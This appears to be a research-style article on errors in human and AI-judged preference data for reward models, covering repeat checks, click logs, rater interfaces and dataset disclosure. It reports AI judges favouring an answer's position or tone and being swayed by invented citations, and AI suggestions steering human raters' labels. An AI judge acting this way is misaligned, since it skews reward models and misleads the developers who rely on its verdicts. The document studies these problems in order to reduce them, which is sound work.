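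A consistent AI judge can still be biased. Qwen 3 8B was an extreme case among the 21 judges tested in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026). It had the highest repeat reliability in the study, 0.992 out of 1, but it chose the answer in one particular position about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected of an unbiased judge.

The size of the effect also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only about 4 points away from an even split in that study. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a dataset of summaries, 908 of its comparisons showed an order bias, and in 794 of those it picked the second summary both times.

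Developers can cancel an order effect by asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities, which doubles the cost. This is easier with an AI judge than with a person, because developers can send the second request without any record of the first.

### Errors that judges share

Tone can also change AI judges' verdicts, whichever order the answers are in. Lukassen and colleagues used answers that a language model had rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The rewrites changed 29 to 38 more verdicts per 100 than repetition did, even among the 2026 language models. Adding an invented citation to the better answer changed 26 to 35 more. Some of these changes are reasonable, since an angry rewrite may be less clear and a fake source is a good reason for marking an answer down. But the rewritten answers were supposed to keep the same content, so a judge whose verdicts change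 this often with tone could train a reward model to give tone more weight than the developer intends.

Combining several AI judges helps less than combining several people whose errors are independent. Mikhailov and colleagues found that their five best judges agreed more with each other (0.46, corrected for chance) than with the human labels (0.28). When one of the five disagreed with the human label, another also disagreed with it 69% of the time. A majority vote of all five did slightly worse than the best single judge. Some of these disagreements may be human errors, because only one person labelled each pair before a reviewer checked it.

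The AI judges' written reasons rarely showed that their verdicts differed from the human labels. People read a sample of the reasons without seeing the answers and tried to infer each judge's verdict. When a judge had disagreed with the human label, they inferred the judge's verdict from 87% of its reasons and the human label from only 2%. A filter that checks whether a reason matches its verdict would therefore pass most of the verdicts that people would reject.

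### What AI judges solve

An AI judge doesn't have to notice that its verdict was recorded wrongly, because software can repeat the question and compare the answers. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when Lukassen and colleagues repeated a question. If a fault reversed 1% of its 10,000 stored labels, a rerun would contradict about 98 of the 100 wrong labels and 178 of the 9,900 correct ones. About one in three of the contradicted labels would therefore be wrong, and the developer could check the contradicted labels against the original outputs. With human raters, a second judgment costs as much as the first, and they may remember their earlier answer.

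Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't prevent the fault, though. The UltraFeedback scores that went wrong came from a language model. Lukassen and colleagues also found that most of the invented citations in the released file of an earlier benchmark for AI judges belonged to other questions. Three of the decision models always returned the first answer when they gave both answers the same probability. A program that stored that answer as a verdict would record a preference the model's probabilities didn't support, and a rerun would produce the same result.

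### Why developers still need human labels

If a developer wants to know what people prefer, only people's choices can show whether an AI judge predicts them. The best judges are still far from perfect at this. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with expert human verdicts, Norman and colleagues found that judges matched people in 79% to 85% of cases, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement. That can't be the whole explanation, because with three equally likely verdicts, 85% agreement would still give

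$$\frac{0.85 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 0.78$$

The 79% to 85% range excludes pairs that people called ties, which probably accounts for much of the rest. In *PRIMEAPE*, too, judges called far fewer ties than people did. A judge that always picks a winner can make people's indifference look like a preference.

The purpose of the labels also matters. If raters only apply a company's written policy, an AI judge could do most of the labeling while the policy's designers check a sample. But under Coyne's authority model, where a group of people has a right to decide, an AI judge can only predict their votes.

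Human labels used to check AI judges have to be accurate. Suppose one judge picks the better answer 90% of the time and another 80%, while each human label is right 80% of the time and all errors are independent. The judges would agree with the labels 74% and 68% of the time, so a real difference of 10 points would look like 6. Correlated errors are more misleading. Ten of the 12 judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer answer more often than people did. If a fault in the labelling tool also favoured longer answers, those judges would match the faulty labels more often, and the developer might pick the most biased one.

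## Ways of collecting preferences that catch or reduce these errors

A data file can contain an answer the rater didn't choose, a rater might choose differently on another day, or a rater may misjudge the answers while choosing. Each of these errors needs a different remedy, and researchers have tested only some of the remedies on preference data.

| Fault | Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
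| The file names the wrong answer | Compare each stored label with a log of the click | Proposed |
| The file names the wrong answer | Ask raters to confirm, with both answers visible | Proposed; similar screens tested on political opinions |
| The choice is unstable | Repeat some pairs in the opposite order | Tried on a small scale |
| The choice is unstable | Allow "no preference" | In common use, with mixed evidence |
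| The choice is unstable | Give consistent labels more weight | Proposed |
| The rater misjudges the answers | Break the answers into separate claims | Tested on 160 people |
| The rater misjudges the answers | State criteria before choosing | Proposed |
| The rater misjudges the answers | Provide guidelines and search tools | Tested by training reward models |

### Checking the record against the click

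Developers can find most false records without relying on anyone's memory. The labelling tool can log each click with the exact text on the screen, each answer's ID number, the side each answer was on, the wording of the question and the software version. A script can then compare every label in the finished dataset with the answer the rater clicked. The log should include the text because, if a fault attached the wrong ID to an answer, a log of IDs alone would match the dataset even though both were wrong.

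Developers can also test the system before any raters start. A program could click through a few hundred pairs, always picking the answer that contains a certain word, and the developer could check that the system recorded those answers as preferred. The test should continue through a small training run, because in OpenAI's 2019 bug the labels were correct but training used them backwards. No published study appears to have measured how many false preference labels these ordinary software checks find.

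To catch a wrong click, the rater has to look at both answers again with the recorded winner marked, because the mistake can't be seen in a log. Confirmation is a weak check by itself, since online participants in a study by Strandberg and colleagues left 59% of altered answers uncorrected. If raters missed the same share of wrong preference labels, a review page would reduce an error rate of 1% to about 0.6%. Asking for a reason instead is no more reliable, because people can give a specific and accurate reason for an answer they rejected.

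Annotators should be able to object to a recorded choice with a single click. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half of them had to enter the right figure whenever they called one wrong. This half flagged fewer figures than the others, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, and their accuracy was no worse overall. A developer with a click log can easily settle a false alarm about a recorded choice, so missed errors matter more.

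### What a 5% repeat sample can show

To test whether choices are stable, a developer can show raters some of their pairs again several days later, in the opposite order and without indicating what they chose before. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating small subsets of items as an affordable check, though they leave open how much checking is enough.

Suppose 20 raters each label 1,000 pairs and later repeat 50 of them, or 5%. If they pick the same answer in 80% of the 1,000 repeats, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, or somewhat more because one person's choices tend to be alike. That is precise enough to be useful for the project as a whole. For a single rater, the margin is about 11 points, so someone who scores 74% may be just as consistent as someone who scores 86%.

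The sample doesn't show which of the other 19,000 labels are unstable. It is also a poor way to find false records, because a fault that reversed 1% of labels at random would lower agreement only from 80% to 78.8%, and a fault that reversed every label wouldn't change it at all. A rater who always picked the longer answer would agree with themselves every time. Reversing the order of the answers does catch a rater who always clicks the left side, since they would contradict themselves on every repeat. The project can measure the average effect of order without repeats. If the tool randomises positions, the 20,000 original choices give the second answer's share to within 0.7 percentage points.

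A dataset can be highly reliable as a whole even if individual choices are unstable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, used random order, a tie option and an attention check. When the researchers repeatedly split the labels into random halves, the two halves gave nearly the same results (reliability of about 0.97). If every choice between answers A and B had a 60% chance of favouring A, two large sets of labels would both favour A about 60% of the time, but a person who chose twice would agree with themselves only 52% of the time.

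### Using consistency to weight labels

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dealt with inconsistent labels by keeping only the preferences recorded as "much better", which left 291 of 821 usable judgments. The resulting dataset is cleaner but contains little information about close decisions.

Giving weak preferences less weight would waste less. If a rater has a firm preference and mismatches come only from random slips, the share of information left in each label on a close pair is

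$$2a - 1$$

where $a$ is the chance that the rater picks the same answer twice. In that study, $a$ was 0.74 for strong preferences and 0.59 for slight ones, which gives 48% and 17%. But the second figure comes from only 29 repeats, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to about a half. A project would need many more repeats before it could set weights this way.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose excluding or giving less weight to answers that show no sign of a real preference, though the effect on reward models is still unknown. Weighting whole raters by their consistency is riskier, because it gives the most influence to people who follow a simple rule, even a bad one.

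### Monitoring and paying raters

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare repeated pairs with the more usual method of having an expert check some of a rater's work. They assume that a rater pays attention to a share $\eta$ of pairs and flips a coin on the rest. Even an attentive rater may be unsettled, so a second number, $\delta$, gives the chance that their repeat choice is effectively random. The probability that the two labels match is then

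$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

Another problem with expert checks is that the expert may simply prefer a different answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that, for three of the four preference datasets they examined, reliably telling careful raters from careless ones would take 100 to 500 checked pairs per rater, even under ideal conditions. Their hypothetical rater produces 1,000 labels a week, so weekly checks would cover 10% to 50% of the work. In their calculations, repeats often needed fewer pairs, especially where preferences were close to evenly split.

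This advantage depends on $\delta$ being small. If $\delta$ is zero, a fully attentive rater always matches, while a rater who attended to only 80% of pairs would have about a 95% chance of at least one mismatch in 29 repeats. But if the 68% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is what attentive raters achieve, then $\delta$ is 0.64, and the 80% rater's match rate would be 64.4% instead of 68%. Telling the two raters apart with 5% error in each direction would take nearly 1,900 repeats. The score also can't distinguish carelessness from unsettled preferences, because the formula depends only on the product of $\eta$ and $(1-\delta)$.

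The same paper works out how to base pay on these checks. It compares each payment scheme with an ideal one in which the developer can see exactly how much care a rater takes. If raters get a bonus for passing a threshold, the developer's loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of checked pairs. If pay rises steadily with the match rate, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. At these rates, going from 50 checks to 200 would reduce the loss to about 43% of its earlier size with a bonus and 25% with pay that rises with the match rate.

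These results describe an idealised rater who weighs money against effort, and Liu, Wang and colleagues did not test the schemes on real workers. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, offering £0.75 to the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small, or participants may already have been doing their best. Paying for consistency could also backfire, since raters could earn more by keeping notes or always choosing the longer answer.

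### Helping raters compare the answers

In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested an interface that uses GPT-4 to split each answer into short claims, each containing one piece of information. The interface fades claims that seem less relevant to the question and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. Raters can still read the full text.

The researchers recruited 160 people through Prolific. Each compared five pairs from HH-RLHF with the new interface and five with a plain one. Their choices matched the dataset's labels 66.3% of the time with the new interface and 61.6% with the plain one, a difference of about 38 judgments in 800. Excluding answers given with complete certainty left 138 people, and the gain among them was 6.4 points. Each comparison took an average of 18 seconds longer with the new interface.

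The improvement is promising, but the study used only ten pairs and measured accuracy by agreement with labels that are themselves unreliable. In a smaller test, 36 people used the full interface and two reduced versions. They agreed with the dataset's labels on 72 of 108 comparisons with the full version, 71 without the connecting lines and 68 without the fading, so the test can't show which feature helped. Shi and colleagues say the interface is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence. One participant warned that raters might analyse the claims without forming an impression of the whole answer.

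Wu proposes asking raters to state their criteria before they choose. This could stop them from inventing a standard to fit the answer they picked, but it might also change which answer they pick, because someone who has written "accuracy" may feel obliged to ignore an unpleasant tone.

Wu also proposes a tournament with consistency checks. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Checking for this can reveal inconsistency without repeating a pair, so remembering an earlier choice matters less. But a rater who chose at random would pass three times out of four, so the tool would need to test many sets of three answers.

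The largest gain came from giving raters better information. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues had the same annotators check three separate sets of preference pairs under different conditions. They then added each set to the same starting data and measured the resulting reward model's average score on several benchmarks:

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
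| No added human-checked data | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus a description of the task and guidelines for judging that pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, including search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the experiment, the researchers trained a model on each of the three sets, and the models scored within 0.6 points of each other. The 0.4-point gain is therefore too small to mean much, and the further 0.7 points from the guidelines may be too. The full procedure produced a much clearer gain. It required annotators to look up facts and have an AI run any code, but they made the final decision themselves.

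This is good evidence for helping raters find out which answer is correct. It is weaker evidence that the labels captured people's preferences better, since several of the benchmarks mainly test factual or logical accuracy. A language model also generated the guidelines, so it had already influenced what annotators looked for.

### When AI help steers the labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how strongly AI suggestions can influence subjective labels. They asked 410 people to mark the themes in excerpts from community conversations. In their main dataset, 40% of the themes GPT-4 suggested were also chosen by most annotators who hadn't seen the suggestions. Among annotators who had seen them, the figure was between 81% and 87%, even when the screen disclosed that the suggestions came from an AI. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made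 people more confident.

Some of the new labels may have been improvements, since annotators can overlook a theme. But the change was large enough to alter what a researcher would conclude from the data. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. GPT-4's score against the human labels also rose from 0.47 to 0.79, which made it appear much more accurate. Developers therefore shouldn't use labels collected with an AI's help to show that the same AI agrees with people.

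A log of raters' edits can't rule out this influence. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people accepted only 24.2% of an AI's proposed video segments unchanged but almost never deleted one. They may have been adjusting the AI's version instead of making their own.

The kind of help raters get affects their accuracy. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check facts in AI-written sentences with different forms of assistance. On 280 sentences where the AI was unsure, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them search results and quotations raised this to 73.3%. This evidence helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped even more when the AI was right, but made raters less accurate when the AI was wrong.

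Evidence doesn't always help, however. In a later round, when raters had more practice, search results and quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the full output along with the AI's confidence made them less accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) suggests that hints help when they make the right answer easy to verify, and mislead when checking them takes too much effort. Raters can easily check a quotation about a medication dose, but they have no comparable test for a claim that one poem is more moving than another.

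It seems safest to show raters evidence about facts but not the AI's verdict. If a developer does show the verdict, the tool should first record the rater's unaided choice. It could also hide the verdict on a random 10% of pairs, so the developer can compare how often raters agree with it when it is shown and when it is hidden. With 10,000 pairs in total, this comparison would measure the verdict's effect to within about three percentage points.

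### Planting false records as an audit

A developer could test its review process by reversing a few recorded choices before raters review them, then counting how many reversals the raters fail to report. Reversing one choice for each of 400 raters would give the unreported share to within about five percentage points. Giving half the raters a different review page would show whether a large change in design helped. The test wouldn't show how many records were already wrong or whether raters' preferences are stable.

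It would also involve deceiving people at work, some of whom may worry about losing future jobs over an apparent mistake. A false record can also change later choices, as the experiments on faces and political opinions showed. The developer should therefore make the swap after the real labelling is finished, and use a pair on a trivial subject. The developer must keep the rater's original choice as the stored label, and failing to notice the swap should never affect pay or approval ratings.

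Raters should consent beforehand to tests that may include misleading screens. Soon after the test, the developer should tell them which record was false, show them their original choice, explain that many people miss such swaps, and let them withdraw their data. This debriefing may not completely undo a change in someone's preferences. It will also make raters more suspicious of later screens, so each person can take part only once.

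Telling raters exactly when to expect false records would avoid most of the deception, but they would probably check more carefully than usual, so the audit would overestimate how many errors they normally report. Scripted clicks are better for finding software faults because they don't require deceiving anyone. Planted swaps are worth considering mainly when a developer plans to rely on raters to catch errors and needs to know whether they can.

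### What a dataset should disclose

Most public preference datasets don't contain enough information for outsiders to check these problems. Ghafouri and colleagues chose the two datasets they studied partly because the same people had rated similar prompts. They say more widely used datasets lack the repeated items, alternative wordings or timing data needed for such tests. A dataset's documentation should include:

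- The exact question, response options and instructions, with the date of any change, and whether raters were applying the developer's standards or expressing their own preferences.
- For each label, the position of both answers, the original rating (including ties), the time and an anonymous rater code.
- How the developer compared the labels with the click log, how many mismatches it found and what it did about them.
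- The number of repeated pairs, the delay, whether the order changed, and both choices for each pair.
- Any AI-written hints, summaries or highlighting, which model produced them, and whether raters saw them before choosing.
- How the developer paid and screened raters, and which labels it removed, reversed or gave less weight.
- Any planted false records, and confirmation that the file contains the raters' real choices.

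Rater codes can make raters easier to identify, especially alongside written reasons or demographic details. If a developer can't publish the codes safely, it could give outside auditors access to the full records and publish the consistency results as totals.
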